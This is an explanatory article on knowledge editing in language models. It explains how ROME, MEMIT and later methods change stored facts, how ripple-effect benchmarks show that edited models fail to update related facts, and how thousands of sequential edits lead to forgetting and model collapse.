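# Ripple Effects and Catastrophic Forgetting: The Limits of Knowledge Editing in Language Models

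## How does a knowledge edit change one fact in a language model?

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing a trained language model's output about one chosen fact without retraining the model. A language model learns facts from the text it is trained to predict and stores them in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into a prediction. Some of these facts are wrong or out of date, and the model never learns a lot of specialised knowledge. Retraining would fix this, but it is impractical to retrain a large model every time a fact changes. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) instead used editing to add the results of the November 2022 US elections to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The edited model gave the new answer to every edited prompt and to 94% of the reworded ones.

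Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). An edit changes the object and keeps the rest, so that the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". Many test edits are deliberately false, because any editing method would seem effective if the model already assigned the new answer a fairly high probability.

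There are several ways to edit a fact in a language model. In-context editing, used by *RIPPLECOT* (2024), puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning continues training on the new fact. Some methods train a second network to predict the right weight changes. Locate-then-edit methods look for the layers that seem to store a fact, then calculate a change to those layers' weights. Most research has focused on this family, which began with ROME and MEMIT. Later work found that models edited this way often fail to update facts that follow from an edit, and that many successive edits degrade the model.

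### The layer as a memory

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called its hidden state, which it updates through dozens of layers. In each layer, an attention step copies information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step processes each token separately. The feed-forward step multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state.

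ROME and MEMIT both assume that the second matrix, W, acts as a linear memory. It takes in a vector called the key, k, and returns a vector called the value, v, so that Wk = v for every stored pair. The key stands for a subject and the value for what the model knows about that subject. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took the idea from 1970s work on associative memory and from evidence by Mor Geva and colleagues that feed-forward layers behave like key-value stores. A layer has to store far more pairs than it has dimensions, so Wk can only approximate v. Both methods therefore assume that W minimizes the total squared error over all the pairs. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because training produces no list of the pairs.

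### ROME, step by step

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) uses causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. The researchers run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record every hidden state. They run it again with random noise on the subject's tokens, so that the model mostly stops predicting "Seattle". Then they repeat the noisy run, restore one hidden state from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward steps accounted for much more of the effect at that token than attention did, and ROME edits GPT-2 XL at layer 18, in the middle of the range of layers where the feed-forward steps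 matter.

The "locate" step in locate-then-edit methods matters less than it seems to. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts individually in GPT-J and found many of them outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. The edits still worked. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised that to 94.8%. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

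With the layer fixed, ROME computes a key for the subject. It runs the subject through the model after each of several short random prefixes, records the vector that enters W at the subject's last token, and averages these vectors. Averaging keeps the edit from depending on one particular context. Without any prefixes, the overall score in the ROME tests fell from 89.2 to 86.1. The key doesn't depend on the relation, so ROME uses the same key for Michael Jordan whichever fact about him is being edited.

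The value must therefore encode both the relation and the new object. ROME finds it by gradient descent, with the weights frozen. It replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector and adjusts that vector, for at most 20 steps, until the model gives the new object a high probability. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Michael Jordan is a", so that the model still treats him as a person after the edit changes his sport.

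What remains is to write the pair (k, v) into W. Of all the matrices that return exactly v for k, ROME takes the one that adds the least squared error on the old pairs. Least-squares algebra gives the answer in closed form: add to W the matrix

Δ = (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C summarises the keys of other text, and the ROME team estimated it from 100,000 keys that they collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. The term v − Wk is the residual, the gap between what the layer should return and what it returns now. The row vector kᵀC⁻¹ determines which inputs receive the correction, and the denominator scales the result so that k itself receives all of it. The whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card. (The code that the ROME team released did not quite follow this formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that it used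 the averaged key in some places and an unaveraged one in others, a slip that matters a good deal once edits pile up.)

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose C and W are both the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Before the edit, the layer returns (1, 0) for k, so the residual is (−1, 1). For any other query key q, the edit adds the residual multiplied by kᵀC⁻¹q / (kᵀC⁻¹k), which here equals the first coordinate of q.

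| Query key | Output before | Output after | Share of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | 0.6 |

Suppose the Space Needle has the key k = (1, 0) and the edit moves the tower to Paris. A question that asks for Seattle's famous landmark has a different key. If that key is (0, 1), the edit does not change the answer, although it should. Another tower with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the correction, although nothing about it has changed. The size of the correction depends on how similar the keys are, not on what follows from the edited fact. The ROME paper acknowledges a version of this limitation. Its edits work in one direction, so changing both "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" takes two edits.

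In a real model, C⁻¹ changes the measure of similarity by discounting directions that are common in ordinary text. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured this "whitened" similarity between keys in LLaMA-2 and found that it matched similarity in meaning poorly. Rephrasing a subject, such as changing "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", generally lowered the similarity from 1.0 to below 0.4, and ROME's success rate fell from 100% to 61% on rephrased subjects. Yet the key for Michael Jordan was very close to the key for a passage about career assists ending in "Kobe". *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) also treats the closeness of two keys as a sign that an edit to one fact will carry over to the other, though the relationship there is not steady.

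Editing one fact about a subject can affect other facts about it, because they have nearly the same key. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, edited two facts about one subject in GPT-J and found that the cosine similarity of the two keys was close to 1. The second edit often undid the first. Unedited facts are affected too. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, gave MEMIT-edited models prompts about a different relation of the edited subject. In 70 to 75% of cases, the models still preferred the new object to the correct answer, as a model might prefer "baseball" when asked a different question about Jordan. When the prompts kept the relation but changed the subject, this happened in 18 to 21% of cases.

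### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles thousands in one go. It gives up ROME's demand that the layer return exactly v for k. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME treats the new fact as an equality that must hold, while MEMIT only asks for a small squared error, and this makes a batch of facts solvable in one step. The update becomes

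Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys, the columns of R are their residuals, and C₀ is the summary of old keys multiplied by a weight. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would move the output for k only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). A larger weight on the old keys protects old facts better and makes the new ones take hold less well.

MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model produce the new object. It then updates the layers in order, starting at layer 3, with each closing an equal share of the gap between the current hidden state at layer 8 and this target. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 closes a fifth of the remainder, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the hidden states after each update because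 changing one layer alters the input to the layers above it.

### Scoring an edit

Three measures are standard for evaluating a knowledge edit. Efficacy is whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalization is whether it also does so when the prompt is reworded, for example as "What sport does Michael Jordan play professionally?" Specificity, which some papers call locality, is whether unrelated facts stay the same, such as whether the model still associates Kobe Bryant with basketball.

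Most papers compute these scores on two datasets. zsRE contains question-and-answer pairs about true facts. In one record, the model must learn that the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, dates from 1958. The tests are a rewording of that question and an unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. An answer counts if it is the model's top choice. The ROME team built the other dataset, CounterFact, from 21,919 false statements. A typical record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two rewordings and ten prompts about neighbours, which are other subjects that really are in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the model assigns "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara" for the university. Specificity requires "Ankara" to be more probable for the neighbours.

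These are the CounterFact results for GPT-J, in per cent:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning, one edit | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| ROME, one edit | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| ROME, 10,000 edits in a row | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |

Specificity needs its own column because a fine-tuned model learns the new answer but then gives it for nearly everything else. ROME and MEMIT look excellent by comparison, except in the last row, where ROME does no better than chance.

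These scores make the methods look better than they are, though. On zsRE, specificity hardly changes after a single edit, because a random question about an Australian strike is unlikely to involve whatever the edit broke. In the ROME paper, every method scored between 23.2 and 24.9, against 24.2 for the unedited model. Specificity does collapse in a badly damaged model, falling from 27.0 to 0.9 in GPT-J after 10,000 consecutive ROME edits. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,000 of these questions and found that Llama 3 agreed with the official answer on only about a third of them before any edit, so much of the test checks for knowledge the model lacked from the start. The CounterFact comparison only detects a neighbour that drifts towards the edit's new object, so a model that wrongly placed the Red Crescent in Istanbul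 could still pass.

Efficacy scores also miss some failures, because neither dataset includes a prompt about the edited subject for which the new object would be the wrong answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) added such prompts in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods they tried failed in this way on all four of their datasets. This failure is expected when an update's key contains only the subject.

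The standard tests have two larger gaps. They don't measure how an edit affects facts that should change with it, or what happens after repeated edits. The three measures cover only the edited fact, its rewordings and facts that should stay the same. In one of the ROME paper's encouraging anecdotes, GPT-2 XL wrote that Liberty Island's surroundings include Loch Lomond after an edit put the island in Scotland. But when Roi Cohen and colleagues tested facts that should change along with the edit, in 2023, edited models often got them wrong. The usual test also makes one edit, scores it and returns to a clean copy of the model, whereas anyone using editing to keep a model up to date would keep editing the same copy. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), by Akshat Gupta, Anurag Rao and Gopala Anumanchipalli, tested repeated edits with ROME and MEMIT and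 found that they caused gradual and catastrophic forgetting.

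## Does an edited model draw the consequences of the new fact?

A model usually does not draw the consequences of a new fact if the edit changes its weights. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, made single edits to four open models and then asked about related facts, some of which should have changed and some not. On average, the models got 38 to 66% of these questions right. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked much better.

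Cohen and colleagues define an edit's ripple effect over a knowledge graph K, a set of triples representing everything the model knows. If an edit δ replaces (e, r, o) with (e, r, o*), its ripple effect R(δ) is the set of other triples that the model must add, change or delete so that K describes the world after the edit. The size of R(δ) is the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because it also changes the Colosseum's country and Rome's language, while giving the musician Prince one more sibling affects far fewer facts.

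### Six tests of one edit

R(δ) can be huge, so Cohen and colleagues only test facts within two links of the edit's subject or object in the graph. They sort the tests into six criteria, which they illustrate with an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince:

| Criterion | Question after the edit | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince joins the answer, because siblinghood runs both ways |
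| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Carminowe's profession joins the answer |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe joins the answer, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe joins the answer, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
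| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

Both kinds of composition take two steps. In Compositionality I, the model must first use the edited fact to get from Prince to Carminowe, then recall a fact about him that it learned before the edit. In Compositionality II, it starts from the record label and must use the edited fact in the second step.

The researchers turned these criteria into a benchmark, RippleEdits, using triples from the public database Wikidata. The benchmark has 2,000 edits about recent facts, 1,000 about random subjects and 1,000 about popular subjects, whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in some month between 2020 and 2022. These add up to 4,000, but the paper's abstract gives a total of 5,000. The recent edits are true, while the others substitute a false answer of the right type, such as making London the capital of France. Each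 edit has about 19 to 27 questions on average, generated from handwritten rules and sentence templates for 54 relations.

The scores cover only edits that took hold and questions whose underlying facts the model could recall before the edit. If an edit gives someone a new mother, for example, a question about the new siblings counts only if the model could already name her children. For GPT-J, this left an average of 801 of the 2,000 recent edits and a third of their questions. The scores therefore reflect fairly favourable conditions.

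### What the edited models got wrong

These GPT-2 results are percentages averaged over the recent, random and popular edits. MEND is one of the methods that train a second network to change the weights.

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
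| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

Aliases were the exception, with every model and method getting at least 86.8% right. Accuracy on logical generalization depended heavily on how popular the subject was. With ROME on GPT-J, it was 53.8% for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an edit to a popular subject is more severe because far more facts depend on that subject. ROME did better in larger models, across sizes from 345 million to 20 billion weights.

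For in-context editing, the researchers began each prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. Averaged over the whole benchmark, this method scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) and 29 points higher on LLaMA (7 billion). GPT-3, which they could edit only in this way, averaged 77.7% on popular edits and 90.3% on random ones. But it got only about a third of the logical generalization questions right for recent and popular edits, partly because it often declined to answer.

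When an edited model gets a consequence wrong, it usually abstains or gives a new wrong answer rather than the old one, so the edit affects related facts without correcting them. The researchers sorted 200 failures for each of ROME and in-context editing on three models. For every method and model, at least 68% were wrong changes or abstentions, such as calling the answer "a mystery". For ROME on LLaMA, 45% were abstentions, 34.5% were new wrong answers or unrelated text, and 20.5% were the old answer.

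### What ought to follow from a false fact?

These scores depend on knowing the right answers, which Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* is not possible for many edits. Editing is a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should take in new information, and philosophers have no agreed solution to it. For example, an edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots doesn't settle whether they are both American, both Canadian or both something else. The conclusion also depends on what else the model believes, so two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without a source or context to help interpret it.

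Prince's mother illustrates the problem. The relation specificity test requires her to stay the same, but one of the logical generalization rules that Cohen and colleagues describe is that siblings have the same mother, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother too. The edit doesn't specify whether Prince gets Carminowe's mother, Carminowe gets Prince's, or the two are half-siblings.

The objection therefore has most force against logical generalization and relation specificity, because both depend on a handwritten list of which relations affect which. It is much weaker against the two kinds of composition. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling and the other facts about Carminowe still hold, then Carminowe's profession is that of one of Prince's siblings, whatever else is unclear. The objection hardly affects aliases and preservation, since another name for Prince still refers to Prince,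 and a new sibling doesn't remove an old one. It is also weak for the recent edits, because these are true and so their consequences are facts about the real world. The objection can't explain away ROME's scores of about 38% on composition.

Hase and colleagues also built a test in which the right conclusion is known exactly. They trained a small transformer, with 83 million weights, on text about an invented world in which some properties make others more likely, as when where someone studied affects their probable occupation. A Bayesian model of the same text gave the probabilities that a rational agent should hold after each edit. The transformer always learned the edited fact, but when the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a further question, it gave the new answer only 1% of the time. This figure may not apply to larger models, since the transformer was very small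 and was edited with a light form of fine-tuning instead of ROME. Still, the result shows that a model can fail to draw the consequences of an edit even when those consequences are clear.

### Why the consequences go wrong

A locate-then-edit update spreads to inputs whose keys resemble the edited one, whether or not anything follows for them. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a similar pattern across all of a model's weights. The gradient of a fact's probability shows how each weight would have to change to make the fact more likely. For two facts x and y, each with a prompt q and an answer a, they compute the cosine similarity of the gradients:

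GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

A high value means that the two facts depend on the weights in similar ways, so a change to one should carry over to the other. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, edited with ROME and MEMIT, edits carried over to related facts better when this similarity was high, with a correlation of up to 0.85.

The measure also helps to explain some odd failures. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models tended to answer "Syria" even when asked what language he speaks. The gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. Qin and colleagues count "Arabic" as correct, but Hase and colleagues question this kind of label, since changing someone's citizenship doesn't change what language they speak. In a bilingual model, edits made in English or Chinese mostly failed to carry over to the other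 language, and gradient similarities across the two languages were close to zero. "Is a citizen of" and "is not a citizen of", however, had very similar gradients, so the new answer carried over to the negated prompt, where it was wrong.

This is a correlation, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, and it disappears for preservation and relation specificity, where the facts should stay the same. Gradients also may not be the best predictor. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of two facts at a single layer, at the subject's last token. The similarity of these states predicted how much an edit to one fact would disturb the other, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.92 across five editing methods and three models, against 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. But the paper measured how far an answer moved, in either direction and for unrelated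 facts too, while Qin and colleagues measured whether the edited model gave the right consequence. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues also chose test pairs that covered a wide range of disturbance, which tends to raise correlations.

A cruder explanation is that the edit links the subject to the target almost regardless of the words between them. Liu and colleagues propose this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* and designed their negation test to check it. In their fact-checking test, the edited model judges whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. A model that has learned the fact should pass, even though the correct answer is now "true" or "false" rather than the target. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, a descendant of MEMIT designed to protect existing knowledge. The first two columns show how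 often the model gave exactly the edit's target.

| Dataset | Target after "is" (%) | Target after "is not" (%) | Statement judged true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 76.5 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 70.9 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 65.8 |

The first three rows and a reversed version of the test both fit the explanation well. In the reversed test, the researchers edited in the negated statement, "is not English", and then prompted with "is". On CounterFact, the model still gave the target 83.0% of the time.

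The last row doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' claim that every method collapses on every dataset. On Wiki-Counterfact, another set of false facts, the model gave the target after "is not" only 4.2% of the time, and it did no worse at fact-checking than at producing the target. It did, however, still give the target a higher probability than the old answer for 78.2% of the same negated prompts. The fact-checking results also vary a lot between models. After editing with AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B produced the target for 86.0% of CounterFact edits but judged only 31.2% of the statements true.

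It isn't clear how much of the negation failure comes from editing. Liu and colleagues give no comparable scores for facts the models learned in ordinary training, and the gradient results suggest that a fact and its negation are entangled before any edit.

### Editing the consequences as well

By 2026, weight edits still handled ripple effects poorly. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Haoben Huang and colleagues used five methods to make edits from the RippleEdits benchmark in GPT-J, then tested related facts. Averaged over the methods, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect other knowledge, had the highest rate of such errors, at 71.2%. GLAME, which uses an external knowledge graph, did best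 on both measures, but its error rate was still 54.5%.

Their remedy, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), plans the edit and its surroundings together. For an edit that changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, one set holds facts that should change with it, such as the First Lady. The other holds facts that should stay, such as the capital and the currency. ROME looks for one value vector at a time. JNO looks for the values of the edited fact and all the facts that should change at once, by minimizing

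L = Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ* | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ) ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term makes each value vᵢ produce its new object oᵢ*. The second keeps each value close to what the layer returns now, and is stricter when dᵢ is high, meaning that the fact's key points in nearly the same direction as the key of a fact that should stay. The third term pulls values together when their keys are close, because sᵢⱼ grows as the distance between two keys shrinks. One matrix has to return all of these values, and returning very different values for nearly identical keys would require a large change to the matrix, which puts other facts at risk. Finally, JNO checks whether the planned values would produce the new answers and abandons the edit if too many fail. On Llama-3-8B, it rejected 31 of 839 edits.

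These are the results for those 839 edits, all about popular subjects, in per cent:

| Criterion | ROME | AlphaEdit | Best other method | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 53.8 | 60.5 | 63.1 | 72.1 |
| Compositionality I and II | 37.3 | 43.2 | 49.3 | 58.2 |
| Subject aliasing | 58.2 | 62.6 | 68.5 | 73.3 |
| Relation specificity | 36.1 | 55.7 | 58.7 | 72.4 |
| Preservation | 36.1 | 41.4 | 49.7 | 63.8 |
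| The edited fact itself | 96.3 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 96.2 |

For this model, Huang and colleagues report relative gains of 7.0 to 28.4% over the best other method on the five ripple criteria, or 4.8 to 14.1 percentage points. The alias scores are lower than in the 2023 study, which left out failed edits and tested each edit by itself. Huang and colleagues included failed edits and made the edits in consecutive batches of ten.

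Every method in the table also received the related facts to edit, so JNO's lead doesn't come from extra information. A separate control with a MEMIT-style update supports this. Simply adding both sets of facts raised the composition score from 39.1% to 43.9%, while planning the same facts jointly raised it to 55.8%. The difference was even larger for relation specificity, which was 46.5% with simple addition and 69.2% with joint planning.

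JNO still doesn't enable a model to work out consequences itself. Someone has to list them first, which the researchers do using a language model and rules mined from Wikidata. Another language model checked a sample of the lists and rated over 95% of the entries valid, though its ratings are subject to the same uncertainty about what ought to follow. No finite list can guarantee that the unlisted consequences will be right, because two updates can agree on every listed fact and still differ on an unlisted one. Adding facts two steps away from the edit improved each ripple score by at most 0.6 points.

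Combining the listed facts is hard too. MQuAKE contains questions that require chaining several facts together. Huang and colleagues used JNO to edit every fact in the chain that had to change, and held out only the final question for testing. Llama-3-8B then preferred the new answer to the old one on 46.4% of two-step questions and 24.5% of four-step ones.

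## What happens to a model after hundreds or thousands of edits?

Each weight edit slightly damages other things a model knows, and the damage adds up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* describes two phases. In gradual forgetting, the model slowly loses earlier edits and general abilities. In catastrophic forgetting, it abruptly loses its earlier edits, fails at ordinary language tasks and stops taking new edits. Researchers have since traced much of ROME's sudden breakdown to a programming error, and some newer methods stay stable for tens of thousands of edits on the standard tests. But in tests closer to real use, most of the older methods were almost useless after 1,000 edits.

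### Two phases of forgetting

The researchers edited facts from CounterFact into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one at a time, without resetting the model between edits. For ROME, they drew four random samples of 1,000 facts, with no subject edited twice. As they edited, they measured whether each new edit worked, how many earlier edits the model had forgotten, and how well it did on four tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews, spot paraphrases, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and tell whether a sentence is grammatical.

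Nearly all new ROME edits succeeded until a breaking point, which came after 100 to 1,000 edits. Before then, specificity fell steadily, scores on four GLUE tasks slipped, and the model forgot a slowly growing share of its earlier edits. Since every edit was about a different subject, each forgotten edit was also an unrelated fact that a later edit had changed. At the breaking point, the model forgot a large number of earlier edits at once and could no longer do any of the four tasks. Fine-tuning with a limit on the weight change never caused a sudden collapse, but the model remembered only a few earlier edits at any time.

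MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. In the main sample, on GPT-J, it broke down after about 1,400 edits and forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits as ROME. GPT-J kept its GLUE scores under MEMIT, while GPT-2 XL lost the ability to spot paraphrases long before the breakdown. As with ROME, the researchers made these edits one at a time.

Their explanation is that the edited layer drifts. The layers of a transformer learn together, so each one comes to depend on the form of the output from the layers before it. ROME repeatedly changes one layer and leaves the rest unchanged, until the other layers can no longer use that layer's output. Consistent with this, the distance between the layer's current and original weights rose steadily during gradual forgetting and sharply at the breaking point. This correlation doesn't show that distance alone would break a model, though.

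With ROME, the jump came from a single edit. Facts that had triggered a breakdown also broke a fresh model when the researchers edited them in first. On a normalized scale, these disabling edits moved the layer's weights by an average of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, about 400 times as far as the 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ for normal edits. The disabling edits did take hold, so measuring efficacy alone would not have revealed the problem. With MEMIT, the fact that triggered the breakdown did no such harm as a first edit, so the damage must have depended on the edits before it.

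### The error in ROME's code

Gupta and colleagues found nothing in ROME's formula to explain such large updates, so they turned to the released code. In two places it used the plain key u, which comes from the prompt without a prefix, instead of the averaged key k:

Δ = (v − Wu) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹u)

If k and u are very different, the denominator can come close to zero, and dividing by it makes the update enormous. Suppose that C and W are the identity matrix, k = (1, 0), u = (0.01, 1) and v = (0, 3). The residual is then (−0.01, 2) and the denominator is 0.01, so one entry of the update is 2 / 0.01 = 200. Using k throughout gives a largest entry of 3, and using u throughout gives about 2. The table shows what the layer returns after each version of the edit:

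| Query key | Released code | Averaged key throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Plain key (0.01, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 1.03) |
| Averaged key (1, 0) | (0, 200) | (0, 3) |
| Another subject (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 120.8) | (0, 2.6) |

The released code returns exactly the right value for the plain prompt, so the edit passes its test even though the output for another subject becomes extremely large. Using consistent keys causes much less damage, but the edit then barely affects the output for the plain prompt.

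Both effects occur in real models. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) independently reports the same error. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that broke the model and 9.60 for normal ones. In nearly all the edits that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single word at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier text to draw on, so its key is quite unlike the key for the same word after a prefix. Llama and Mistral models mostly avoid this problem because their tokenizers put a special token first.

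With consistent keys, the bad cases no longer broke GPT-2 XL. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, stayed below 71. It was 69 before editing and reached as much as 26,085 with the released code. But only 5% of these edits succeeded in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J. Adding a random prefix to the test prompt raised both figures to 100%, although generalization stayed at 17% and 33%.

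Gupta and colleagues tested the corrected code with 5,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, first resetting the model after each edit and then making all the edits in a row. The results are in per cent:

| Code and test | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, separate edits | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
| Corrected, separate edits | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| Released, edits in a row | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
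| Corrected, edits in a row | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |

ROME's sudden collapse was therefore largely caused by a bug, which probably also contributed to its chance-level scores after 10,000 edits in the MEMIT paper. The bug does not explain the gradual loss, because specificity still fell from 80.6% to 59.5% with the corrected code, on a test where guessing would score 50%. On average, the right answer for a neighbour was only 0.16 percentage points more probable than the edit's new object. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance on other tasks still declines after many edits.

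### Keeping the damage from adding up

An update affects every key that resembles the edited one, so each later edit adds a small error to the earlier ones. The weights drift faster when the updates point in similar directions. Ten thousand updates of size 1 move the weights by 10,000 if they all point the same way, but by only 100 if they are all at right angles to one another.

AlphaEdit tries to keep updates away from existing knowledge. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, describe it as a MEMIT-style update with an extra step. Before editing starts, AlphaEdit collects keys from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and finds the directions that these keys hardly use. It then multiplies each update by a matrix P that keeps only those directions. If k₀ is a preserved key, Pk₀ = 0, and so

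(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀

In two dimensions, if the preserved key is (0, 1), P sets the second column of the update to zero, so no edit changes the layer's output for (0, 1).

AlphaEdit computes P only once, so P doesn't cover directions that later edits add. Fang and colleagues blame this for a collapse they saw in LLaMA-3.1-8B on zsRE. Between 2,000 and 5,000 edits, AlphaEdit's efficacy fell from 95% to 18% and its specificity from 65% to 3%. But the number of edits before collapse varies a lot with the set-up. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEdit still had 86% efficacy on zsRE after 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, but scored zero on Mistral-7B.

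Ma and colleagues studied lifelong normalization, a step shared by several editors that survive long sequences. For each edit, these editors compute a gradient g, which shows how the layer's output should change to make the new answer more likely. They keep a running mean m and standard deviation σ of these gradients over all the edits so far, and replace g with

(g − m) / σ

The editor then looks for a weight change that produces the rescaled changes in output, with a penalty on large weight changes. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the gradient that all edits share. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (11, 0) point in almost the same direction, but subtracting a running mean of (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are at right angles. Dividing by σ controls the size of the updates.

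According to Ma and colleagues, this stability reinforces itself. Small updates change the model slowly, so the running statistics stay accurate, which keeps the next updates small. Early edits can then help later ones. Ma and colleagues found that the second half of a sequence went better when the first half had been applied first. Their proof assumes that the gradients' mean and spread change less and less as editing continues, an assumption they could check only indirectly.

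They also built StableEdit, an editor that starts with warm-up edits to settle the statistics and corrects for correlations between the gradient's dimensions. These are the zsRE results, in per cent, for Llama-3-8B after 20,000 edits in batches of 100. UltraEdit is an earlier editor that uses lifelong normalization.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.8 | 35.8 | 38.9 |
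| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 81.2 | 26.3 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 87.4 | 49.5 |
| StableEdit | 90.6 | 88.4 | 48.2 |

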